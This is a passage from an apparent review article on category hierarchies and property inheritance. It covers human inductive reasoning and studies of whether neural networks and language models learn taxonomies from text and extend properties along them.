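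Sloman's account, which relies on overlapping features, has trouble when a category's features are not yet known. Murphy and colleagues imagine a friend who has a new kind of dog called a muffelet. A listener can infer that it has four legs and probably barks, though nobody has ever associated those features with the name. The listener has to get them from the is-a link between muffelet and dog. After that, comparing features may be enough for further guesses. The two accounts are therefore compatible if people use is-a links for unfamiliar kinds and feature overlap for familiar ones. Overlapping features also suit neural networks, which can represent them without a separate entry for each category.

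### Where inheritance gives wrong answers

Many general statements have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins do not. A hierarchy can handle this by storing "cannot fly" under "penguin". An upward search from "penguin" finds this exception before it reaches "can fly" under "bird", so the exception overrides the default. This works only for exceptions that someone has entered. A reader who knows only that the kakapo is a parrot will wrongly conclude that it can fly.

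Defaults also make the inference inductive rather than deductive, because if birds only tend to fly, one more fact about a bird can overturn the conclusion that it flies. English often uses the same form for strict rules and for defaults, as in "mammals have lungs" and "birds fly", so a learner cannot tell from the sentence alone whether exceptions exist. Some statements describe a category as a whole and do not apply to its members. For example, "dogs are common" does not imply that the Lundehund, a breed of dog, is common.

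James Hampton showed in 1982 that people do not always treat is-a links as transitive in everyday speech. They may accept that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, yet deny that a car seat is furniture.

Other properties follow a different structure. A bear that eats infected salmon may catch a parasite from them, although bears and salmon are far apart in any taxonomy. Kemp and Tenenbaum report experiments in which people learned who eats whom and then judged how far diseases and genetic properties would extend. A tree predicted the judgments about genetic properties better than a food web did, but the food web was better for diseases. People also expected disease to pass from prey to predator more than the other way, which distance in a tree cannot capture because it is the same in both directions.

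Things also belong to several hierarchies at once. Breakfast cereal is both a grain product and a breakfast food. Ross and Murphy found in 1999 that people relied more on categories like "grain product" for questions about a food's composition, and more on categories like "breakfast food" for questions about when people eat it. Categories can also lead to contradictory conclusions. In a standard puzzle from artificial intelligence, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, the links alone don't determine whether Nixon was a pacifist. Quillian had already found a single predefined hierarchy "uncomfortably rigid" for large and varied bodies of knowledge.

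Part-whole links need different rules from is-a links. A dog is a mammal and a tail is part of a dog, but a tail is not a mammal. A car may weigh a tonne, but its steering wheel does not. Some properties do pass from whole to part. If a car is in Oslo, its engine normally is too. Others pass from part to whole, so a car with a scratched door is a scratched car. To infer properties from a part-whole link, a reasoner therefore also needs to know whether each property passes along the link, and in which direction.

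## Can a model learn a taxonomy from text without being given one?

Quillian entered is-a links by hand, and the students in Murphy and colleagues' experiment memorised theirs. A language model is given no taxonomy and is trained only to predict the next token in text that mentions robins, birds and animals in passing. A controlled experiment from 2026 shows that small models can still learn a simple hierarchy this way. It is harder to tell what models have learned from ordinary text. The evidence is weakest on whether a model represents which of two related words is broader, and inheritance depends on that distinction.

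### The dispute over explicit structure

In a 2015 review of commonsense reasoning in artificial intelligence, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus asked whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People answer immediately, though few can have read the answer. Davis and Marcus concluded that machines need organised knowledge of categories, time, space and physical objects, in a form they can reason with. They listed taxonomic reasoning among the few areas where hand-built systems had already succeeded.

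Marcus also argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that a network that learns from examples is not guaranteed to generalise to new cases. A rule such as "for any x, if x is a mammal, x has lungs" contains a variable, so it covers even a mammal that nobody has mentioned before. He described a network that was trained to copy its input using only even numbers written in binary. It failed on odd numbers because the last digit had been 0 in every example. He proposed a hybrid system that learns from data but also has symbols, stored knowledge and explicit reasoning.

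Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had defended the opposite view in *Semantic Cognition* (2004). They trained a network that took an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and learned to output the matching properties, such as "fly". The network had no stored links from one category to another. During training, its internal activity came to differ first between animals and plants, then between birds and fish and between trees and flowers, and finally between individual items. Rogers and McClelland proposed that human knowledge works in a similar way, with categories as clusters of similar activity patterns.

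Both sides agree that structure matters, but they disagree about whether someone has to supply it and whether it has to consist of symbols. Marcus's examples are mostly deductions, while Rogers and McClelland mostly explain graded judgments such as property induction. A network could do well on the graded judgments and still be unreliable on the deductions.

### What clues does text contain?

Some sentences come close to stating an is-a link. In 1992 the computer scientist Marti Hearst listed several phrasings that signal one, now called Hearst patterns, including "birds such as robins", "robins and other birds" and "birds, especially robins". One of Hearst's examples mentions bow lutes "such as the Bambara ndang". A reader who has never heard of a Bambara ndang learns from this that it is a kind of bow lute.

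Next-word prediction directly rewards a language model for learning these patterns, because learning which words name birds helps it predict what follows "birds such as". But the patterns cover only a small share of the is-a links that people know, and reporting bias makes them even rarer for obvious cases. They can also suggest false links. For example, "animals other than dogs, such as cats" contains the words "dogs, such as cats", which match the pattern and wrongly imply that cats are dogs.

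Other clues come from the contexts in which a word appears. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. That makes "robin" and "bird" similar, but similarity has no direction, so it can't show which is the broader term. The distributional inclusion hypothesis, which Maayan Geffet and Ido Dagan set out in 2005, supplies a direction. It holds that a broader word should appear in the characteristic contexts of a narrower one, but not the other way round. A simple measure of this is

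inclusion(u, v) = (number of u's contexts that v shares) / (number of u's contexts).

Suppose "robin" has 10 characteristic contexts, "bird" has 40, and they share 8. The inclusion of "robin" in "bird" is 0.8 and the inclusion of "bird" in "robin" is 0.2, which correctly suggests that "bird" is broader.

The hypothesis fails when writers avoid the broader word. People write that a dog barked at the postman, not that a mammal did, so "mammal" lacks many of the contexts of "dog". Word frequency also causes errors, because a very common word appears in most of a rare word's contexts whether or not it names a broader kind.

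The third clue is shared properties, which can group things without a category word. If text describes both robins and sparrows as laying eggs, building nests and having feathers, those properties alone put the two birds in a group. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a mathematical account of how a network could build a hierarchy from such overlaps.

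### Why a network learns broad distinctions first

Saxe and colleagues simplified the kind of network that Rogers and McClelland had used until they could solve its equations exactly. The input x identifies an item. A first set of weights, W¹, turns it into activity in a hidden layer, and a second set, W², turns that activity into predicted properties:

ŷ = W²W¹x.

After each example, training changes both sets of weights slightly to reduce the squared error. The network is linear, so it only multiplies and adds.

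A four-item variation on one of their examples is enough to show what happens. Each item has one property that all four share, one that it shares with the others in its kingdom, and one of its own.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
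| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links a grouping of the items to a grouping of the properties, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. The singular values can be calculated from the number of properties that each pair of items shares. An item shares three with itself, two with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. For each distinction, the square of the singular value is the sum of the canary's counts with items on its own side, including itself, minus the sum of its counts with items on the other side. For oak against rose, the oak's counts are used instead.

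The singular value s also determines how long the network takes to learn the mode. Starting from a very small strength ε, a network with one hidden layer needs a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate. Without the hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly varies with s. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are as follows.

| Mode | Sum | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
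|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A network with a hidden layer separates animals from plants well before it separates a canary from a salmon, even though it isn't given the two kingdoms as categories. The hidden layer causes this gap because the weights on each side of it grow faster once the weights on the other side have grown. As a result, each mode stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, starting with the strongest.

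This order produces temporary mistakes. The table below gives the network's score for "flies" as it completes each stage.

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All four modes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the network gives a salmon a score of 0.5 for flying, even though no training example paired salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who say that worms have bones. The network makes these errors because it treats the canary and the salmon as animals before it can tell them apart, and the same process also lets it make useful guesses.

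The trained network also extends new properties along the hierarchy. Suppose it learns that canaries have a new property, and training adjusts only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. The property's score for another item then depends on how similar that item's hidden activity is to the canary's. The salmon scores 0.37 and the oak 0.14. If the network had been taught the property earlier, when it had learned only the two broadest modes, the salmon would have scored 1 and the oak 0.21. Children's guesses narrow with age in a similar way.

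A new item is closer to the Lundehund case. Suppose the network learns only that a "blick" moves. The corresponding formula gives the blick a score of 0.79 for growing, 0.5 each for flying and swimming, and −0.21 for having roots. The scores would be the same if the property were the label "is an animal" instead of "moves". A taxonomy that stores "grows" under "living thing" would give a definite yes for growing. The network reaches the right conclusion by similarity, so its answer is a matter of degree even when it should be certain.

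The same equations lead the network to represent a ring, a grid or an ordering when the data have that structure, so the model is not specific to trees. This partly addresses the complaint that a single hierarchy is too rigid. But the network receives clean lists of true properties, not text, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out much of human semantic ability, including keeping track of who did what to whom in an event.

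### Latent taxonomies in language models

Sobotka and colleagues tested the same idea in language models, using the balanced tree of eight invented entities from the previous section. A training sentence might read "bisder chubbles bragely". No sentence named a category or stated that one thing was a kind of another. The only sign of the hierarchy was that some entities shared more properties than others did.

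The researchers mixed these sentences into the continued training of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). Each training batch contained 28 sequences of text from the model's original training data and four from the invented world. Three of the four covered the shared properties, one for each level of the tree, and the fourth contained the properties needed for the test. The models trained on this mixture for 5,000 steps, then on ordinary text alone for another 5,000.

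For the test, the researchers gave one entity an extra property P, which the training text never paired with its closest relative, the target. Each of the six entities outside that pair got an extra "control" property of its own. If the model generalises along the tree, it should find P more probable for the target than it finds the controls, since P belongs to the target's nearest relative. The measure is

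induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ_f [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ_i log p(C_i | f(E)) ],

where E is the target, F is a set of 12 sentence templates, f(E) is a template with the target filled in, and C is the set of six controls. An advantage of zero means no preference. If the logarithms are natural, an advantage of 0.69 means that P is typically about twice as probable as a control.

Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B both behaved as predicted. They gave P the highest probability for the entity to which the training text gave that property, and a lower probability for the target. The control properties got the lowest probability for the target. Removing the shared properties from the training text eliminated the gap between P and the controls, so the preference was caused by the shared properties and not by the nonsense words or the sentence templates.

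The hierarchy also appeared inside the models. Sobotka and colleagues took each entity's activity pattern from a middle-to-late layer and used a clustering program to pair up the most similar ones, then the most similar pairs, and so on. This reproduced the tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly for Pythia 160M. Because the program always returns a balanced binary tree, only the grouping of the entities is evidence that the models learned the hierarchy. There are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, and the same procedure did not find the right one before the models were trained on the invented facts.

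These results are evidence that a model can sort things into a hierarchy without being given the categories. They do not show that the model reasons with a tree, because Sloman's feature overlap ranks the entities in the same order and would predict the same preference for P. The experiment also tests induction rather than inheritance. Sobotka and colleagues' models had seen six shared properties for every entity, over thousands of training steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly when Lampinen and colleagues gave it only a new category's parent and asked for everything that followed.

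**Size and prior training.** The induction advantage was mostly larger in models that had already trained for longer on ordinary text. It was smaller in larger models when the amount of invented text stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, whereas a small one benefits more from storing what the entities share. In the Pythia family, larger models memorised the facts faster and generalised more slowly at first, which fits this explanation. However, the models differed in learning rate as well as size, because each kept the rate from its original training run. Developers also normally train larger models on more data. The result therefore does not show that large models are worse at induction in general.

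Once training no longer included the invented sentences, both the memorised facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps. In another experiment, a model trained on one taxonomy and then on a second that regrouped the same entities lost the first grouping. It also learned the second less well than a model that had never seen the first. By contrast, an editor can regroup entities in WordNet without interference from the old grouping.

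The researchers also trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone and gave them P and the controls only in the prompt. Both models extended P to the closest relative of the entity that had it, so they could apply a hierarchy learned in training to new facts in a prompt. When the prompt contained examples that implied a different grouping, the models shifted to that grouping as the number of examples grew. Examples in a prompt can therefore correct an outdated taxonomy without retraining the model, but misleading ones can also override a correct taxonomy.

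The invented world is much tidier than the real one. Its eight entities form a perfectly balanced tree, with no exceptions, errors or categories that cut across each other. The facts also appeared in every batch, because the models did not even memorise them when they appeared less often. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it, but have not tested this. They repeated the Pythia 160M experiment with much larger batches, in which the invented text made up only about 0.1% of each batch. The model learned more slowly, but the order of the three probabilities stayed the same.

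### Looking for the hierarchy in trained models

Nobody controls which facts an ordinary model's training text contains, so researchers look for traces of a hierarchy in the model's vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed a geometry for these hierarchies and tested it on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 WordNet concepts. They started from the idea that a model represents a concept such as "animal" as a direction in its vector space. Moving along that direction should make animal words more probable without affecting unrelated concepts.

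For a broader and a narrower concept, Park and colleagues derived that the vectors should satisfy

l_animal · (l_mammal − l_animal) = 0.

The part of "mammal" that goes beyond "animal" is therefore at right angles to "animal". If the same holds for birds, changing a mammal into a bird alters what kind of animal it is but not how strongly it counts as an animal, so it stays in the broader category, as inheritance requires. In Gemma, the vectors came close to fitting the equation.

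Two forum posts, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, object that these right angles appear practically everywhere, even where no hierarchy exists. A short calculation shows how this could happen. If n word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, p is their average, and c is the average of any k of them, then p · c and p · p both equal 1/n, so p · (c − p) = 0 whatever the words mean. Real word vectors only approximate these conditions, and Park and colleagues estimate concepts in a more elaborate way than by averaging, so this does not refute their result, but it does mean that right angles alone are weak evidence of a taxonomy.

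Another explanation is based on how often words occur together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) measured how much more often pairs of words appear near each other than they would by chance. On average, this excess falls roughly exponentially as the words get further apart in the WordNet taxonomy. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism".

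Nava and Wyart then worked out what this implies for word2vec, an older program that builds word vectors from co-occurrence. They proved that if the excess depends only on distance in a balanced binary tree and shrinks as that distance grows, the main directions of variation among the vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. The result resembles that of Saxe and colleagues, but Nava and Wyart started from pairs of words in text instead of lists of properties. In a small taxonomy of organisms, one direction separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

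The same pattern appeared in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Across many small trees sampled from WordNet, these vectors matched the predicted structure much better than vectors assigned to the wrong words did. Vectors computed from the idealised co-occurrence formula also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues reported. Nava and Wyart conclude that a model can develop this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy.

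That finding helps the case for learned structure by explaining how a hierarchy can get from text into a network without anyone entering it. But it also makes the geometry less informative about inference, because word counts can arrange vectors like a taxonomy whether or not the model uses that arrangement to decide that a Lundehund has lungs. The theory covers word2vec, not the training of language models, and the tests left out words with more than one sense among the candidates.

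Other work recovers more of the hierarchy. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a direction for each attribute and infers that one concept falls under another if the first scores highly on the second's attributes. This recovered WordNet's is-a links among animals from a LLaMA model with an F1 score of up to 77.1 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed and false links. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to a model's intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player".

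### Which word is the broader one?

Robins inherit the properties of birds, but the reverse does not reliably hold. A model that represents only how closely two words are related might therefore extend a robin's red breast to all birds.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B encode the direction of a relation. They put pairs of words from WordNet into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the relation from the model's internal activity. They then swapped the two words in each pair. If the probe had learned direction, its answers should switch between hypernymy and hyponymy and be as accurate as before.

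On Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs that had started as hypernymy, and from 0.89 to 0.65 for those that had started as hyponymy. Unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91. The smaller models showed similar drops. The probe therefore picked up direction, but unevenly. Diera and Scherp take this to mean that models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. That interpretation is uncertain because reversing a pair also reverses the right answer, so 0.65 is the probe's accuracy at recognising hypernymy in pairs that had started as hyponymy.

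In a second experiment, Diera and Scherp broke Llama 3.1's activity down into thousands of separate features and removed the 256 that mattered most to the probe for each relation. The probe's preference for hyponymy weakened about five times as much as its preference for hypernymy, which suggests that the information about hypernymy is spread over more features. They measured the effect on the probe, not on Llama's output, so the experiment does not show that Llama uses these features when it answers questions.

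A stricter test gave much lower scores. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six relations between nouns, using Llama 3.1 8B, two other language models and a set of fixed word vectors. The two words in each pair always came from different sentences, so the probe could not benefit from their appearing together, and no test word had appeared in the probe's training. The researchers also subtracted the scores of probes trained on random vectors, to remove whatever a probe could achieve without information from the model.

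To score for direction, the probe had to predict the right relation for a pair of words and the reverse relation when the words were swapped. Llama 3.1 did best, but it scored only 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.17 for hyponymy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random vectors. The part-whole relation scored 0.07 in both directions. Cao and colleagues also tested transitivity by training the probes only on direct links, such as robin to bird, and testing them on indirect ones, such as robin to animal. Scores fell as the number of links grew, and Llama's dropped below zero at nine links.

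The two studies differ in too many ways to compare their numbers directly, but one difference may explain much of the gap. Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, so the model could process them together. Cao and colleagues tested whether the relation was already present in the vectors of two words the model had processed separately. A model might be able to work out which word is broader when it processes both, without storing the answer in either word's vector. That would be enough to answer a question that names both words. It would help less with the question about the Lundehund's lungs, which mentions neither dogs nor mammals, so the model has to supply those broader categories itself.

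Low scores can also reflect the limits of the probe. Cao and colleagues used linear probes, which miss anything a model encodes nonlinearly, and the language models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters. They note that their findings contrast with how well language models do on other tasks that require knowledge of word meanings.

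## Do language models extend properties along the categories they know?

A hierarchy in a model's vectors is of little use unless it affects the model's answers. Sobotka and colleagues found that small models extend a new property to an entity's closest relative, but they used invented entities and never named a category. Tests with real categories are more direct, such as checking whether a model infers that robins have a property if birds do. This inference needs two premises, that robins are birds and that birds have the property. Most tests state one premise in the prompt, and the model must supply the other from its weights.

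### When the prompt gives the rule but not the link

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) gave a model the statement that mammals have belly buttons and asked whether a whale has one. The prompt omitted the fact that whales are mammals and included distractors, such as the statement that a fish does not have a belly button, so the model had to identify which category applied.

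The researchers generated 30,906 training examples from ConceptNet and WordNet and fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge statements true or false. They removed the is-a links from half of the examples, because otherwise the model learned to answer "false" whenever a link was missing. Half of the test statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | 65.2% |
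| The statement, the rule and distractors | 88.8% |
| All of these and the is-a links | 99.7% |

The score for the statement alone is a baseline for what the model could recall or guess without the rule. Without that baseline, a reader might attribute the entire 88.8% to inference.

Talmor and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on the is-a links separately. It answered 99.7% of the questions correctly when it had all the necessary links right, but only 13.0% when it had them all wrong. This pattern would be expected if the model applied a rule, since a model that classifies whales as fish should deny that they have belly buttons. Adding the correct links wherever the model had one wrong raised its overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%. In another version, they replaced real properties with labels such as "group-1" so that the model could not recall the answers. Accuracy was lower,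 at 76.9%, but it depended on the links in the same way.

Similarity could explain much of this too. To choose between the rules about mammals and fish, a model only has to pick the word closer to "whale". A wrong choice would then produce both the wrong link and the wrong answer. The researchers also trained an older type of network that started from fixed word vectors and had no previous training as a language model. It scored 61.3% on the statement alone and 76.1% with the rule and distractors, so some of the benefit did not require a pre-trained language model.

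RoBERTa's skill also carried over to part-whole relations, which the inference training had not covered. On chains such as "a hand has a cell and a cell has an atom", it scored 86.9% without the linking fact and 70.8% when given only the statement.

### When the prompt gives the link but not the property

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) did the reverse by telling models that a "wug" is a robin and testing whether the models then predicted that a wug can fly. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one respect (minimal pairs), such as "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly". A model gets a pair right if it assigns "can fly" a higher probability after the correct animal. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 models on animals, where guessing would score 50%.

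| Version | Correct sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word | A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented word | A wug is a robin, so a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin, so a wug can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin, so a wug can fly. | 47.2% |

When a test uses invented words, a model can't succeed by recalling the whole sentence, because no training text describes a wug that is a robin. But it could still succeed by associating "robin" with "fly". The models also chose correctly for the invented word in 41.3% of the cases where they had chosen wrongly for the familiar animals. In those cases, they can hardly have extended the property from the familiar animal to the invented one, because they had not attributed it to the familiar animal.

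The distractors control for association, because both sentences in a pair now mention robins and penguins and differ only in whether the wug or the dax can fly. A model therefore has to track which invented word goes with which bird. When the distractor came between the relevant bird and the property, large models that predict text from left to right tended to give the property to the word introduced most recently. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was right only about 24% of the time, even on pairs where it had the underlying fact right. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance on a smaller sample.

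Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt corrected much of this failure. With up to six examples, most of the 12 open models they tested improved until they did about as well with invented words as with familiar ones.

Worked examples can also teach a shortcut. In some prompts, the right answer in the examples was always the first invented word, and in others it was always the second. The researchers then asked questions where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. With the original wording, most models did not follow the shortcut. When the researchers rephrased the test as a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several older models followed it and sometimes scored below chance. Versions trained to follow instructions stayed above chance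 on both wordings, although one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, tended to choose the first word. The failures on COMPS therefore seem to have more to do with trouble keeping track of words in a prompt than with missing knowledge of categories.

### Do models guess the way people do?

Inheritance is a deduction if the property holds for every member of the category. For weaker inferences, researchers can compare models with people, using the patterns that Osherson, Smith and colleagues described in 1990. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Han, Ransom and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 of these patterns. They wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked the models and 110 people which argument in each pair was stronger. The arguments concerned an unspecified "property P", so neither the models nor the people could recall the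 answer.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 showed the effects of similarity and typicality in all three domains, as people did. GPT-3.5 often reacted to superficial features such as the order of the arguments. Since similarity alone predicts both effects, GPT-4's success is not evidence that it used a hierarchy.

GPT-4 and people disagreed about how some extra examples affect an argument. If flies have a property, that is some reason to think bees have it too. In two of the three domains, people found this kind of argument weaker when it also included an example from a different category, such as an orangutan. Han and colleagues suggest that people ask why someone would mention an orangutan, and conclude that the property is not specific to insects. GPT-4 treated the extra example as further support, which is not clearly a mistake. Under the simple prior described earlier, in which a property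 mutates as it passes down a tree, learning that another animal has the property can only make it more likely that bees have it.

GPT-4 also avoided the inclusion fallacy for birds. It judged that robins having a property was better evidence that ostriches have it than that all birds do. People showed no preference on those questions, and GPT-4 showed no reliable preference on the mammal or vehicle questions.

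In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 single arguments. For conclusions about a particular kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings predicted people's almost as well as the similarity-coverage model did using human similarity judgments. But when the argument went from one kind of mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to draw conclusions that go far beyond the stated evidence.

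### Category membership or similarity?

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate the effect of is-a links, such as "a penguin is a bird", from that of similarity. They asked four open models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" A model that used only is-a links would say "yes" with equal confidence for every bird. One that used only similarity might say "yes" more readily for bees, which resemble birds in some ways, than for penguins, which are atypical birds.

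The researchers collected 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and the same number of pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were among the things most similar to the category, and half were among the least similar. They measured similarity both from word vectors and from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the second measure, a bee is closer to the category of birds than a penguin is.

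The models gave the right answer for 79–90% of the pairs, where guessing would score 50%. On average, they leaned towards "yes" for both typical and atypical members, and towards "no" for non-members. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members when the researchers used the odd-one-out measure. Greater similarity made "yes" more probable for both members and non-members. Category membership therefore usually decided the answer, while similarity affected how strongly the model favoured it.

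In another check, Rodriguez and colleagues changed the property between the premise and the question, for example by asking whether robins "have feps" if birds "are daxable". The models answered "no" 83–98% of the time, so they were not just answering "yes" whenever two nouns were related.

The behavioural test may overstate the role of category membership. Both measures of similarity came from outside the models, and a model may represent penguins as closer to birds than either measure does. Some of the apparent effect of category membership would then be an effect of similarity.

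**Swapping part of a model's activity.** Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the place where the models compute the answer. They used distributed alignment search, a method that tests whether part of a network's activity plays a proposed causal role. Here the proposed role was to represent whether the second noun names a kind of the first. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a question whose answer should be "no", such as whether orchids are daxable if birds are.
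2. Run it on one whose answer should be "yes", such as whether robins are daxable if birds are.
3. Copy a selected part of the activity from the second run into the first, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Check whether the answer about orchids changes to "yes".

A training procedure finds which part of the activity to copy, and the researchers then test that choice on new pairs. To check whether the method could produce arbitrary results, they also trained it to make the models answer with two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", but this worked less well.

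Swapping usually worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. The model has processed both nouns by then, which fits the earlier suggestion that models infer the relation from the two words together.

The researchers also tested the swap on conflicting pairs, in which the members were dissimilar to the category and the non-members were similar to it. The table uses the odd-one-out measure of similarity. Its last column shows a separate test in which the researchers reversed the two nouns.

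| Model | Correct answers | Swap works, all pairs | Swap works, conflicting pairs | "Yes" becomes "no" when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% | 49% |

If the copied activity represented only category membership, the swap should work equally well on conflicting pairs. But its success rate fell by 17 to 18 points, or by 3 to 5 points when the researchers measured similarity with word vectors. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of category membership and similarity are entangled. However, the models probably make more mistakes on these pairs even without a swap, which may explain some of the fall.

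The reversed questions ask things such as whether birds are daxable if robins are. Inheritance does not support a "yes" here, though a person might reasonably guess it by induction. Even Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "yes" to "no" only about half the time. A different prompt raised Gemma 2 2B's rate from 24% to 55%, so the result also depends heavily on wording.

### Extending categories to pictures

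A language model that has learned from text that parrots are birds might also identify a parrot in a picture as a bird. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested this by connecting a Qwen3 language model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors. They kept both networks fixed and trained only a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input in place of words. The image encoder had learned from pictures without any text, so knowledge of what "bird" means could come only from the language model.

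The researchers trained the model on questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" about 1,216 everyday categories. In the strictest version, they withheld all 53 broader categories, so the word "bird" never appeared in the training questions. They then asked the model whether new pictures contained a bird.

Models of three sizes did better than chance. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 score of 78.4 out of 100. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2, and flipping a coin roughly 49.

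As a control, Xu and colleagues replaced the weights of the two smaller language models with random numbers. After the same training, these systems recognised parrots in new pictures but were close to chance on birds. The link from parrots to birds must therefore have come from what the language models had learned from text.

The researchers next asked whether the model was following a rule such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird". If so, it should not matter what the pictures labelled "crow" look like. They shuffled the labels in two ways before training:

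| Labels for the training pictures | Example | Macro F1 for withheld categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Crows labelled "crow" | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a category | Penguins labelled "crow" | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | Kayaks labelled "crow" | 50.0 |

The model generalised just as well when pictures of penguins were labelled "crows" and pictures of eagles "cardinals", because the pictures with bird labels still resembled each other. When pictures of kayaks were labelled "crows" and pictures of hummus "cardinals", its score fell to about chance. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Across the 53 broader categories, success also depended on how much a category's pictures looked alike, while the language model's accuracy on the same category in text made no detectable difference.

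A rule that ignored appearance would not produce these results, but the language model might still have one. When the labels make no visual sense, the projector might learn which pictures go with "yes" for each word without ever producing a vector that the language model treats as a crow, in which case the rule would not be applied.

Xu and colleagues also tried swapping the labels of whole categories, so that pictures of school supplies had the names of birds. The models scored 51.5 on the withheld categories, not significantly different from the 57.5 they scored without the swap. The researchers count both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But flipping a coin would score about 50, so the result is only weak evidence that any group of similar-looking things can stand in for birds.

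Training on images can also change how a model uses categories in text. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with versions trained further on images and text. The image-trained versions often did better on text-only questions that required a taxonomy, but their knowledge of the taxonomy was much the same. A model can evidently have learned an is-a link without reliably using it.

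### Strict rules, defaults and exceptions

Suppose a model is asked whether a particular bear has the T9 hormone, after reading either "all bears have the T9 hormone" or "some bears have the T9 hormone". Similarity cannot explain why its answers would differ, because that bear is equally similar to other bears in both cases. Earlier experiments found that adults and children from the age of four extend a property most readily after "all bears", less readily after plain "bears", and least readily after "some bears".

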